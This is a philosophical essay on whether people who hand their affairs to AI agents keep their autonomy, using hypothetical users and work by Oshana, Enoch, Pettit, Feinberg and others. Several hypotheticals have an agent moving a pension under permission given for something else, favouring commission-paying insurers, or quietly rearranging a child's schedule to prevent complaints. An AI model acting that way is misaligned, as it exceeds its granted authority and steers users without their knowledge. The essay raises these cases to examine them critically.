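Imagine a man who wants to be a slave. He has thought about it for years, knows how he came to feel this way, and would choose the same master again. By the tests of endorsement and history, his wish may be entirely his own. But he can't leave the estate without permission, and his master decides what work he does and whether he may marry. Walsh, in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, describes the paradox of the willing slave as the problem of explaining a choice not to choose. Oshana (1998), in *Personal Autonomy and Society*, argues that autonomy requires certain relations with other people, so it can't depend only on what goes on in a person's head. On that view the slave isn't autonomous, however sincere he is. Likewise, Ben's wish to delegate could be his own without showing that he governs his life.

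### Control over one's own life

Oshana holds that autonomous people actually have power over the choices that shape their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes two of her cases. "Taliban Woman" may not earn a living, travel without a male relative or have any say in her daughters' schooling. Oshana denies that this woman is autonomous, even if she endorses her life, because she can carry out her plans only as long as other people allow it. The second case is a newly released prisoner who would rather go back to prison. Oshana considers him autonomous despite this preference because he now runs his own life.

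On this account, people can lose their autonomy by being directed, but never just by wanting to be. Ana keeps hers because she could change her arrangements next week. Dev's situation is far milder than Taliban Woman's but has a partly similar structure, because banks and employers have decided how he must deal with them. Ben is harder to classify because nobody directs him, but he has less actual power over his money than he formally has.

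Philosophers call accounts like Oshana's relational. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar edited the collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) partly in response to a feminist complaint that autonomy had come to mean the self-sufficiency of the "self-made man". Some relational theorists claim only that people learn to govern themselves through parents, teachers and friends. Others, including Oshana, hold that autonomy partly consists in having a certain standing among other people. Neither group thinks that needing help is a failure. If they are right, Ben's dependence on an AI is not in itself an objection to his life, and a critic has to say what is wrong with the way he depends on it.

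### Monks, soldiers and devoted spouses

Oshana's view seems to imply that many people who willingly give up control, such as a monk who vows obedience or a soldier who enlists and then follows orders, lack autonomy. Andrea Westlund objects to the assumption that a woman who freely accepts a subordinate position can't be governing herself. John Christman thinks Oshana has built an ideal of equality into the definition of autonomy. Oshana has a partial reply, since she accepts that other values can outweigh autonomy, so the monk may have less autonomy and still have a better life.

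Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* explains why both sides can seem right. It discusses Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites his guests, moves cities for his job, and is proud to serve him. If nobody has pressured her, Garnett thinks she has second-order autonomy, because it was up to her whether to live this way, but lacks first-order autonomy, because within that life what she does depends on her husband's will. He compares her to a novelist who agrees to write up somebody else's plot, so that the story is less fully her own than if she had invented it. A soldier who enlists freely is in the same position while following orders. Garnett doesn't deny that such a life may be better overall than a more independent one.

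On his account, devotion doesn't make most spouses less autonomous. He defines deference as treating the fact that another person wants something as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. A wife who puts her husband's interests far above her own isn't deferring in this sense, and may well refuse to buy him cigarettes because smoking harms him. If her devotion made her less autonomous, a parent's devotion to a baby would do the same.

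Trusting an expert's judgement also differs from deferring to her wishes. Garnett imagines a patient whose doctor recommends medicine X and then leaves the room. He reads an open email on her screen and learns that she has a grudge against him and wants him to take X because it will harm him, though she judges that Y is best for his condition. If he still trusts her expertise, he takes Y, because he was relying on her judgement, not her wishes. Most delegation to AI resembles this. Ben accepts the fund his agent picks because he thinks it picks well. But he has no such email, so if the company had set the agent to favour insurers that pay it a commission, he would be carrying out the company's wishes while believing that he was relying on good judgement.

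### Self-trust and competence

On other theories, called substantive, a person must have certain values, attitudes or abilities to be autonomous. The strongest versions rule out some wishes because of their content. Stoljar, for example, has argued that people who act on oppressive norms they have absorbed, such as the belief that a woman should defer to men, aren't autonomous even if they have reflected on those norms. If the wish to hand over one's affairs were also ruled out, none of the four contented delegators would count as autonomous, including Ana. Garnett objects that a country can govern itself badly and still be self-governing, and he sees no reason why a person can't do the same.

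Paul Benson's version is weaker and probably more useful here. He describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as a mental illness. Because she trusts him and the medical establishment behind him, she comes to believe that she is incompetent. Benson thinks she has lost autonomy, although she can still reason well, because she no longer regards herself as fit to answer for what she does. Carolyn McLeod also requires self-trust but adds that it must be justified, so people who overestimate or underestimate their competence don't meet her condition.

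AI makes this condition harder to apply. The woman in Benson's example had a falsely low opinion of herself. If Ben's agent chooses investments better than he does, his low opinion of his investing is accurate, and it would be strange to count him as less autonomous for holding it. He would have a problem if he also came to think himself unfit to decide whether to work fewer hours or end a friendship. An agent may know far more than he does about the financial side of those decisions, but that doesn't mean he is the wrong person to make them.

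### Being ready to answer

Westlund offers a test of autonomy that doesn't restrict what people may want. She proposes that an autonomous person is disposed to answer for the commitments that guide her actions when other people challenge them. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate role. One is prepared to respond to her critics' arguments, even if they never convince her, and the other isn't. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. The Deferential Wife would almost certainly fail the test, because any reasons she gave would be her husband's.

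Ben could pass this test without knowing much about his finances. If a friend asks why he holds a particular fund, he may only be able to say that the agent chose it. But he can explain that he lets an agent choose because he would rather spend his evenings with his children and the results have been good. Those are his own reasons, and he can defend them. He would do badly if he had nothing to say, or if he forwarded his friend's question to the agent and sent back its reply.

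An advantage of the test is that it involves the person whose autonomy is in doubt. *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription* (2022) recommends an approach like Westlund's when a person and an outsider disagree about her autonomy. But the test may be too easy to pass, since the contented slave could defend his way of life and still need permission to go home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who have thoroughly absorbed an oppressive norm are often confident in defending it. Stoljar argues in *Answerability* that being able to answer may be enough to make a person morally responsible, but isn't enough to make her autonomous.

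Mackenzie suggests that these theories describe different dimensions of autonomy. Self-determination depends on a person's opportunities to make and carry out important decisions, self-governance on her skills and capacities, and self-authorization on whether she regards herself as entitled to decide. Dev lacks some of the opportunities and Ben lacks some of the skills, but both may still think they are entitled to run their lives.

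### Living by one's values and having the last word

Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, divides autonomy differently, into non-alienation, which means that a person's life accords with her deep commitments, and sovereignty, which means that she has the last word. He imagines that he is committed to a diet, for the sake of his health and the people he loves, and then gives in to a dessert. He had the last word but went against his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away, Enoch's evening fits those commitments better, but he no longer has the last word.

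A well-aligned AI, one that reliably acts on its user's real commitments, could do what the son did on a much larger scale. Suppose Ben used to make 100 decisions about money each year, and 80 of them fitted what he cares about. He made the other 20 when he was tired or tempted. An AI agent now makes these decisions for him, and 97 of them fit. The company then removes the button for overruling the agent, because customers who use it usually regret doing so. Ben's finances now match his commitments better than ever, but he no longer has the last word on any of the decisions.

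The 17 extra good decisions don't give Ben back any say over them, and restoring the button wouldn't by itself make his decisions better. He might sensibly accept less say in return for better decisions, or the reverse, as people do when they ask a friend to hide the biscuits. But he would still be giving something up, and a company that reported only the rise from 80 to 97 would leave out that loss.

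Enoch notes that Mikhail Valdman denies that sovereignty is worth anything. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* challenges one common defence of it, that choosing for ourselves lets us exercise our reason. Slaves can exercise their reason too, since thinking a choice through doesn't require being free to make it. So if sovereignty is valuable in itself, it must be for some other reason. Enoch relies largely on examples like the dessert, which will persuade only people who already think the son has taken something from his father. Sovereignty is also useful in practice, because a person with the last word can correct an agent that misjudges their commitments or doesn't notice that they have changed.

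### A last word that nobody uses

Suppose the company restores the button and Ben never presses it. The King of the United Kingdom has a similar power over legislation, because a bill becomes law only with royal assent. No monarch has refused assent since 1708, and few people think the King governs the country. But a restaurant owner who never overrules an excellent chef is still in charge of the restaurant.

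The restaurant owner and the King differ in what would happen if they objected. If the chef began serving something the owner hated, she would notice and could stop it. If the King refused a popular bill, he would cause a crisis and might well lose the power to refuse another. An unused power to overrule is therefore worth something if the person would notice when to use it and using it would work. Ana could be like the restaurant owner. Ben may not recognise a bad mortgage when his agent proposes one, in which case the button gives him little protection.

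Enoch's work on nudges suggests a further condition for full autonomy, which is that a person lives by her commitments because she had the last word and used it well. Nudges change the setting of a choice to influence people without forcing them. Enoch imagines that he keeps kosher but is tempted by bacon, and that a cafeteria owner helps him by moving the bacon away from eye level. He can still take it, and he ends up living by his commitments, so he has both sovereignty and non-alienation. But he thinks something is missing, as when a skilled archer hits the bullseye by a fluke.

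An agent's good decisions could lack something similar. When Ben decides to give a tenth of his income to charity and the agent arranges it, his decision explains why the payments suit his values. If the agent had started the payments because it predicted he would approve, and he never looked, the match would be the agent's doing, even though he could have cancelled them. Ana can avoid this without approving every payment, as long as the payments follow from aims she has set. Enoch likewise allows that someone who takes expert advice on a pension and then decides can be fully autonomous.

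### Four steps in taking a task back

An objection often works only if the person can take the task back. She can do that only if she has the legal right, knows that she can, has the skill to do the task, and if the people and institutions she deals with still accept her doing it herself.

| | Legal right | Knowledge that one can | Skill | A world that accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
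| Ben | Yes | In general, but perhaps not task by task | Not until he relearns | Yes |
| Cleo | Yes, as an adult | Perhaps only in theory | No | Possibly |
| Dev | Yes, he can cancel his agent | Yes | Yes, for now | No |

The legal right is the easiest step to provide, and the one people are most likely to mistake for all of the steps. A company can truthfully tell all four that they may cancel at any time.

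Knowledge requires more than having read the terms. Ben knows he can close his account. But if the agent moved his pension two years ago under a permission he gave for something else, he can't reclaim control of that decision, because he doesn't know he gave it up. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu warns against authority that comes from default settings or broad consent. Users should be able to see what an agent did, on whose authority and for what purpose, and to suspend, change or revoke its permissions one by one.

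Mateescu also thinks delegation is legitimate only if it preserves people's practical capacities. That seems too strict as a general rule, since a taxi company has no duty to make sure its passengers can still drive. The requirement is more plausible for the abilities people need to supervise the agent. Ben doesn't need to know double-entry bookkeeping, but he can't supervise the agent's work if he can't tell a good year from a bad one.

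Who can supply a missing step also differs. A provider can explain what its agent has done, but only Ben can relearn his skills, and only the banks can start dealing with Dev again. Both men can also move to a rival agent. That doesn't return the decisions to them, but they still choose which agent makes those decisions.

### Giving up the right itself

Some people might want to surrender even the legal right. Mill considers the extreme case in *On Liberty*, where he argues that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He reasons that we normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all liberty after that one choice, so respect for liberty is no reason to hold him to the contract.

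Mill objects to the permanence of selling oneself into slavery more than to the obedience. His treatment of Mormon polygamy supports this reading. He condemned the practice but opposed forcible interference as long as anyone dissatisfied could leave, partly because the women had consented. Enoch criticises him for treating the women's consent as if it settled the matter, without asking what conditions had shaped it. The freedom to leave still matters, because a monk who may leave his order, a soldier whose term will end, or someone who subscribes to an AI agent by the month hasn't given up their freedom permanently, as Mill's slave does.

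The scope of a commitment matters as well as its permanence. People who buy a lifetime annuity, which pays a fixed income until death, usually can't get their money back, but they can still make all their other decisions. An irrevocable contract giving an AI authority over someone's money, work, home and medical care would come much closer to Mill's case of selling oneself into slavery, even if the AI served that person well.

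Ben has signed no irrevocable contract. But if his skills fade, and banks and employers later stop dealing with people directly, he may end up just as unable to take charge again, without having made any single decision that a court could refuse to enforce. Mill's argument applies to bargains, so it gives a reason to void the contract but no remedy for the gradual loss of control Ben could face.

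### Depending on a provider

Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the republican idea of freedom, holds that a slave is unfree even if a kind master lets him do as he likes his whole life, because the master could interfere at any time. Pettit calls this domination. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, also treats domination as a power that need not be exercised, but adds that having power over people isn't always domination. A good basketball coach, for example, decides who plays and how they train, with the team's consent and for its benefit. Power becomes domination when it is illegitimate, which plausibly depends in part on whether its holder could use it against the interests of those under it.

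Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, but the idea also applies to the company behind an ordinary agent. Ben's provider could double its price, change which insurers the agent favours, or close the service. On Pettit's view, Ben is dominated if nothing would stop the company from doing these things against his interests, even if it never does them and his agent serves his values faithfully for the rest of his life. An electricity supplier could also harm its customers, but in many countries a regulator limits what it may charge and when it may cut them off. Similar rules for agents, or a right for Ben to take his records to a competitor, would reduce the company's power over him even if its behaviour stayed the same.

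A sceptic will say that an unused power does no harm and that only the likelihood of interference should matter. Republicans usually answer that people at someone's mercy learn to flatter them and keep quiet. The point about flattery is weaker here, since Ben has no reason to flatter a company with millions of customers, but he has reason to accept whatever new terms it sends him. Ana can refuse them and do without an agent. Dev can play one company off against another, but he has to use an agent, so he must accept any terms that all the companies adopt.

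### Doctors, trustees and one agent for everything

People have long let others decide serious matters for them, often without being able to take back control. Hardly any patients could treat themselves. The beneficiary of a trust, whose money a trustee manages, may have no right to end the trust, and voters can't take back a share of lawmaking. These arrangements protect people in other ways. Patients can refuse treatment or ask another doctor. Trustees must act in the beneficiary's interests, and a court can remove those who don't. Voters can dismiss their representatives, and opposition parties and journalists have reasons to expose representatives' failings in the meantime. So an AI agent needn't leave its user able to do everything alone, if she has comparable protection.

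That protection is harder to provide when one system handles nearly everything. A patient usually judges her doctor using information from other sources, such as a friend with the same illness or a newspaper report. If one agent reads her post, summarises the news, finds the second opinion and drafts the complaint, all her ways of checking the agent depend on the agent itself. A slight bias in the agent would affect both the decision and her chances of discovering the bias.

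Small influences also add up. Enoch gives the example of someone who raises the subject of holidays only after a good dinner, when his partner is more likely to agree to his plan. Doing this once is a minor matter, but Enoch thinks a relationship in which almost every conversation went like this would plainly fall short of respecting her autonomy. Mateescu observes that delegation to agents tends to run continuously in the background, so a user may have thousands of such exchanges without attending to any of them.

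The number of areas a person hands over also affects whether she governs her life. Oshana's account concerns a person's life as a whole, not each decision in it, so someone who leaves her medical treatment to a doctor can still direct the rest. She can also fire the doctor without losing her accountant. But if one AI agent handles her health, money and work, all three are affected at once when its provider shuts down or changes its terms.

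She could reduce these risks by using agents from different companies, with one managing her money and another checking its work. But she would get less help from each, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from having information about all of its user's affairs.

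## What is lost by people who never ran their own affairs?

Ana, Ben and Dev all managed their own lives before an AI did it for them. Cleo grew up in a household that an AI ran, so she never gave anything up. If she has lost something, we can see it only by comparing her life with the lives of people who grew up differently, or with the life she might have had.

### The shifting baseline

In a one-page essay in 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that scientists in his field tend to mistake the stocks they found at the start of their careers for the natural state, and measure decline from there. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. If a bay holds 1,000 tonnes of cod and the stock falls by 30% during each scientist's career, 343 tonnes are left after three careers. The stock has fallen by 66%, but each scientist has seen a loss of only 30%. As a remedy, Pauly suggested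 taking old anecdotes seriously, such as one about a colleague's grandfather, who complained in the 1920s that bluefin tuna were getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark, where tuna later became rare.

The psychologist Peter Kahn reached a similar idea by talking to children. In a 1995 study that he describes in *Environmental Amnesia*, he and a co-author interviewed 72 children in inner-city Houston, one of the most polluted cities in the United States. Two-thirds said they knew about air and water pollution, and many could explain it well, but only a third thought that Houston had any. Kahn thinks this is because they had little experience of cleaner places to compare it with.

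One claim is that younger people come to regard a poorer state of things as normal. A separate claim is that those who remember better conditions die, so eventually nobody alive can report the change.

There is a fair amount of evidence that the norm moves. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies comparing how older and younger people, mostly farmers and fishers, saw their surroundings. Older people held the higher baseline on 55 of the 64 measures that pointed clearly one way. But each study questioned everyone at a single time, so none followed a norm as it fell. Older people may also remember a better past than there was, although Soga and Gaston doubt that this explains much, because nearly all the places studied had deteriorated. By contrast, Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence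 of shifting baseline syndrome*, found that experience made no significant difference to how abundant environmental managers thought various birds were or ought to be. Managers probably have bird counts to consult, which most fishers don't.

The most striking evidence on the loss of witnesses comes from floods. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, examined 1,293 Czech settlements founded over nine centuries that included seven extreme floods. For about 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements higher above the water. The following generation built as low as before. Fanta and colleagues infer that the memory depends on living witnesses, but they admit that people may have remembered the danger and decided that being near water every day was worth it. New settlements also moved uphill in a comparison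 area outside the main flood region, which makes the link with memory less certain. Forgetting can be much faster. Mongabay's *Extinct animals are quickly forgotten* (2010) reports that researchers who interviewed people along the Yangtze in 2008 concluded that the river's dolphin was in danger of being forgotten, only two years after a survey had failed to find one.

Cleo's norm has presumably moved. She regards having an AI plan her week as ordinary, and her grandparents don't, but her norm isn't necessarily worse. Biologists can count the cod in a bay, and more cod plainly means a healthier bay, but nobody thinks that a person who makes more decisions is always better off. Norms can also rise. Soga and Gaston note that this is possible in theory even for nature, though they found few cases. It has clearly happened with personal freedom. Many women whose great-grandmothers needed a husband's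 consent to take a job now find it normal to choose their own career.

A lack of witnesses is a smaller problem for Cleo than for the fishers. Her grandparents can tell her what it was like to run a household, and after they die she will still have several centuries of novels about people deciding whom to marry. Pauly would expect such records to help, but Kahn (2026), in *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature*, argues that a norm formed in early childhood is too deeply held for historical records to correct easily, though he calls the research so far modest. The Houston children could define pollution without noticing it around them. Cleo might similarly be able to explain what it means to make up her own mind without noticing how rarely she does it. If Kahn is right, she would learn more from planning her own weeks for a month than from her grandparents'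 stories.

### Children who used to walk home alone

The nearest thing to a long record of shrinking agency concerns children. Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund (2023), in *Decline in Independent Activity*, collect evidence that children have much less freedom to do things away from adults than they had fifty years ago. English parents of primary-school children, for instance, have become far less willing to let them travel alone:

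| Parents who let their child | 1971 | 1990 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk home from school alone | 86% | 35% | 25% |
| use buses alone | 48% | 15% | 12% |

In the United States, the share of children who walked or cycled to school fell from 47.7% in 1969 to 12.7% in 2009. The decline wasn't inevitable in a rich country, since most Finnish seven-year-olds could still walk or cycle to nearby places alone in the early 2010s. Gray and colleagues note that children now have more say over their clothes and food. But most of the 8- to 12-year-olds in a US poll reported in After Babel's *What Kids Told Us About How to Get Them Off Their Phones* said they couldn't be out in public without an adult.

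Gray and colleagues also describe something very like a shifting baseline. They write that the change was so gradual that many people barely noticed it, and that some young parents don't know that five- and six-year-olds once played largely unsupervised. This is an observation rather than a finding, since they cite no survey of what young parents know.

Gray and colleagues' main claim is that the loss of independence is a primary cause of the rise in anxiety and depression among the young. Over roughly the same decades, American children's average anxiety scores rose by one standard deviation, and young people became less likely to believe that they control what happens to them. Psychologists call this belief an internal locus of control, and people who lack it are more prone to depression. The researchers propose that children acquire it by handling things themselves, so less practice leads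 to less confidence and then to worse mental health. Much of this is conjecture. They know of only one study that directly examined how children's experience of control affects this belief, and it concerned how controlling young children's mothers were.

Other writers accept that independence has declined but dispute the effects of that decline. ParentData's *What's behind the decline in teen mental health* objects that the evidence is indirect, and that a decline spread over several decades can't explain why the trend changed around 2012. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that phones and social media caused much of the harm. He and Gray agree that children suffer from a lack of free play, but Gray denies that social media is a major cause.

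The latest systematic review does not support Gray's claim, in an interview for Scientific American's *Is Too Little Play Hurting Our Kids?*, that the evidence for his view is "overwhelming". *Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years* (Ramsden, Jerebine and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 studies and found that children who could get about by themselves were more physically active. Only two quantitative studies looked at whether these children had better mental health, which was too little evidence to tell. *Early outdoor play predicts trajectories of child mental health* (Dodd, Cordwell and colleagues, 2026) gives Gray some indirect support. It followed 4,151 children in Scotland and found that each extra day a week of outdoor play between the ages of two and four was associated with about 8% lower odds of later being in the group whose emotional problems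 grew rather than the group whose problems stayed low. But parents supplied all the data, and few two-year-olds play outdoors without an adult nearby.

Even if Gray is entirely right, the comparison with Cleo is loose. The English figures record what parents permit, and a child whose parents keep her indoors may long to get out. Also, locus of control is a belief about having control, which is different from wanting it. Cleo may firmly believe that she controls her life, because the AI does whatever she asks.

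### Growing up with AI

No child has yet had an upbringing quite like Cleo's, but many teenagers use AI. In an autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, nearly a third used chatbots every day (Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*). More than half had used them for schoolwork, and one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help (CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*). Personal uses were less common; 16% had chatted casually with a chatbot and 12% had sought emotional support or advice from one (Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026). In February 2026, one in five adults under 30 said they got emotional support from chatbots, a higher share than among older adults (Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*).

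These figures predate the launch of Muse and Dots, and they describe young people who mostly ask AI questions rather than have it run their affairs. "Emotional support or advice" could mean asking how to calm down before an exam or whether to leave a boyfriend. None of the surveys measured how much teenagers wanted to decide for themselves, and no study seems to have tested whether people who started using AI early want less control than people who started late.

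Such a study would be hard to do well. Suppose researchers asked people what bonus they would need before letting an AI choose their pension fund, and 20-year-olds named $8 on average while 60-year-olds named $20. Growing up with AI might have weakened the younger group's wish to choose. Or people might just care less about pensions at 20, in which case today's 20-year-olds will name $20 when they are 60. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask a new group of 20-year-olds the same question every few years. If each group named less than the last, age couldn't explain the decline, but AI would still be only one of many things that had changed. Comparing families who got the same agent when their children were at different ages would help separate its effect from those other changes. Researchers can't collect earlier answers retrospectively, so they would have to start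 measuring before most children have an agent.

### Being deprived of something one never wanted

In the plainest sense, to deprive people of something is to take it away from them, and nobody took anything from Cleo. But people also call a childhood deprived when the child went without something she should have had, whether or not she ever had it or wanted it.

People who never ran their own affairs can be compared to a girl who can't read because her village has no school. She has never wished to read, because nobody she knows does and she has no idea what she would get out of it. Most people would say that she is missing something, and would regard her lack of interest as a result of the problem, not as evidence that there isn't one. They wouldn't need to show that her preferences had changed.

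How much Cleo is missing depends partly on the world around her. Being unable to read was no disadvantage before writing existed, but today it makes a person easy to cheat with a contract. If banks, employers and hospitals deal only with AI agents by the time Cleo is 40, being unable to deal with them herself may make little difference to her everyday life. Under the capability approach, lacking that option could still count as a loss, but it would be odd to single Cleo out as deprived when nobody else has it either.

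Reading also leads people to things they may come to love. Cleo may have done well in this respect, since she has received a great deal without having to look for it. Her AI could have introduced her to Portuguese, chess and the cello, when her parents would have managed only football. A machine that read aloud could give the village girl most of the world's stories, but she would have to trust it to read them accurately. Cleo has to trust her AI with more, because it also chose which stories she heard and could predict, from years of watching her, which ones she was likely to enjoy.

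### The right to an open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that someone can violate a child's right to a freedom she is still too young to exercise. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but someone who cut off its legs would already have violated its right to do so later. Feinberg calls such rights "rights-in-trust", which adults hold for the child until she is old enough to use them. He discusses a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and worries that an education that prepares a child for only one way of life closes off all the others. In his view, children should reach adulthood with as many options open as possible.

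This explains how somebody could have wronged Cleo without changing any of her wishes. If she turns 18 unable to live without the AI, her parents have taken away a choice they were keeping for her. Her contentment wouldn't show that she had that choice, just as an Amish boy's contentment with farming wouldn't show that he could have become an engineer.

Feinberg's principle would require Cleo's parents to let her practise, though not to ban AI from the house. At six she could pick her own coat and be cold. At twelve she could run out of pocket money halfway through the month, and at sixteen plan a trip and miss the train. The AI could warn her about real dangers and explain afterwards what had gone wrong. But for years her parents would have to accept worse results than the AI would have achieved, for the sake of an ability she might never use. They would also need to know how to run a household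 themselves. If they have forgotten, Cleo's own children will have even less chance of learning it at home.

Claudia Mills, in *The Child's Right to an Open Future?* (2003), argues that parents can't keep every option open and shouldn't try. A child who spends four hours a day at the piano won't become a gymnast, while one who tries a dozen activities may never learn what it is like to be very good at one. Growing up inside a religion gives a person something that sampling all of them doesn't. Her argument is persuasive against Feinberg's view that parents should keep "as many as possible" of a child's options open. Raising a child to be self-reliant also rules out some options, because she may never be able to relax and let herself be looked after, as Cleo does without effort.

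A more modest version of the principle would avoid this criticism. It would require only that a child reach adulthood able to take up some reasonable range of lives and to leave the one she grew up in. A pianist's parents can meet that standard, since a pianist who gives up music still knows how to look for something else to do, but Cleo's parents might not. Switching is also easier in one direction than the other. Someone who learned to run her own life can quickly hand it to an agent, as Ana did, while someone who grew up with the agent would first have to want to run her own life and would then need much longer to make the change.

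### No earlier self to consult

If Ben doubts whether his wish to delegate is really his, he can ask what he would have thought of it ten years ago. Cleo can't do this, because every standard she could use to judge her upbringing came from it. She would very likely pass John Christman's test of autonomy, since learning how her wish to delegate arose probably wouldn't make her disown it. But a girl raised to obey her future husband might pass just as easily.

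Feinberg saw a version of this problem. An adult needs a self to shape her own life, and she can't have shaped that self without already having one. He answers that self-making doesn't begin at any one moment. Even small children have leanings of their own, and if parents take these into account, the child plays a growing part in deciding who she becomes.

On this view, what matters is how the household treated Cleo's objections. Suppose that at nine she hated swimming. One AI might have told her parents, asked her what she would rather do, and let her try judo, which she didn't much like either. Another might have predicted the complaint and quietly moved swimming to a day when her best friend went, so that she never complained. The second AI may have given her a happier childhood, but the first gave her practice in wanting something other than what someone had planned for her. An adult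 with that practice has some basis for questioning the rest of her upbringing.

This helps a historical theorist judge how Cleo grew up, but not what she wants now. If she had the second AI, her wish to delegate has a poor history, but that history did not suppress different wishes she already had. Calling her wish inauthentic would suggest that it did. It seems more accurate to say that she has had few chances to form wishes of her own about how to live, and that she could still have such chances.

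### Tocqueville's mild power

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville describes a society of people in something like Cleo's position. He imagines despotism in a democratic country and concludes that it would be gentle. A vast protective power would stand over the citizens, see to their security, anticipate their needs, make their pleasures easy and manage their main concerns. It would seldom force anyone to act, but would often stop them from acting. It would be like a parent's authority, except that it would aim to keep people children for ever rather than prepare them for adulthood. The only thing left for it to do, he writes, would be to "spare them all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

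Tocqueville was writing about centralised government, whereas Cleo's AI serves one household, which could in principle dismiss it, but two of his points still apply to her. He thinks losing freedom in small matters is especially dangerous, because they come up every day and people give way without noticing. This challenges the view that an agent may take over all the small decisions as long as people keep the large ones. He also doubts that people who have stopped running their own affairs could choose good rulers at an occasional election, because they would have had no practice in judging anything.

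Both points are weaker than they look. Tocqueville offers no evidence that people who delegate small matters vote badly, and aristocrats with large households of servants usually had political opinions. His picture of lost adulthood also makes the past look better than it was. In 1840 most women, servants and farm labourers had little say over where they lived or what work they did, and millions of Americans were slaves. Cleo may have more control over the main course of her life than most people of that time. But a labourer's daughter had to work out for herself whom to trust, how to make a week's money last and what to do when it ran out, and Cleo, for all her options, has had almost no such practice.

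### Is deciding like farming?

Her best reply is that every generation drops skills, as people with GPS stopped navigating by the stars. Almost no one in a rich country can now grow enough food for a family or make cloth, and people aren't worse off for it, because farmers and factories do these things better. Running one's own affairs may be the next skill people drop.

For much of what people now decide, this seems right. A loaf is no less nourishing because somebody else baked it, and the cover and price are what matter in car insurance. If Cleo never learns to compare policies, she will lose no more than a person who never learned to plough, provided that somebody competent oversees the agents, as agronomists and inspectors oversee farms.

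Other decisions are different because making them is part of how people find out what they want. A baker needs to know only that the customer likes rye, but an agent that picks Cleo's career needs to know what she would care about over many years, which isn't a fact it can look up. People usually discover this by trying things, disliking some of them, and being responsible for what comes next. A sufficiently good AI might correctly predict that she would be happy as a marine biologist. But it would be predicting what she would become after living the life it had picked, and it might predict just as accurately that she would be happy as a lawyer. If Cleo doesn't choose between the two, the choice will depend on the AI's defaults or whatever her parents once told it.

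Cleo could reply that most people drift into their careers, through a teacher's encouragement or an uncle's firm, and learn to care about them afterwards. That is true, so the gap between her and her grandparents is smaller than they imagine. But her grandparents could quit, and at some point each of them had to think about whether to. Cleo has probably lost very little by never comparing insurance policies, but she may have lost a good deal if nothing in her first 18 years required her to work out what she wanted. Her parents could have prevented that without giving up the AI, by having it leave her Saturdays unplanned.

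## Are contented delegators better or worse off?

People can lose something without being worse off. Someone whose broken leg has healed, for example, soon loses the knack of using crutches and doesn't mind. Cleo may never have had to work out what she wanted, but whether that makes her life worse depends on what well-being is, meaning what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain matter. Desire theorists think people do well when they get what they want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

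### Pleasure and the experience machine

A hedonist would judge Ben's arrangement by how his days feel. Ben spends fewer evenings with bank statements and more with his children, so he is probably better off. His approval of the arrangement doesn't settle the question, because he might be pleased with his agent and still be bored most afternoons. Any panic he felt if the service closed would count too. But if his experience over his whole life is at least as good as it would otherwise have been, a hedonist has to conclude that he is no worse off, however little he decides.

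The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine", a passage in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like while they float in a tank, convinced that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Most people say they wouldn't plug in for life, although they would enjoy life in the machine more than reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this doesn't prove hedonism false, since most people could be wrong about what is good for them. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about living in reality because doing so is valuable.

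Critics' rival explanation for people's refusal to enter Nozick's machine is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Everyone who hears Nozick's story believes they are living in reality, so refusing the machine also means keeping the life they have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story, telling participants they had been in a machine all along and asking whether they wanted to leave. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds that people's reluctance to plug in may come from such biases. Dan Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has already spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports these results and adds a survey in which Boris would be equally happy either way.

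| The choice | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Plug in, starting from reality (Weijers) | 16% |
| Stay in, when real life is a maximum-security prison (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Stay in, when real life is a millionaire's in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| For Boris, when the machine is far more enjoyable (Weijers) | 54.5% |
| For Boris, when both lives are equally enjoyable (Rowland) | 10% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the last result badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. But they had to explain their choice, and of the 73 who chose reality, Rowland found only one who said that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that when both lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one requires no sacrifice. Even people who suspect that reality doesn't matter have a reason to choose it in case it does, so a 90% majority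 may reflect a very slight preference.

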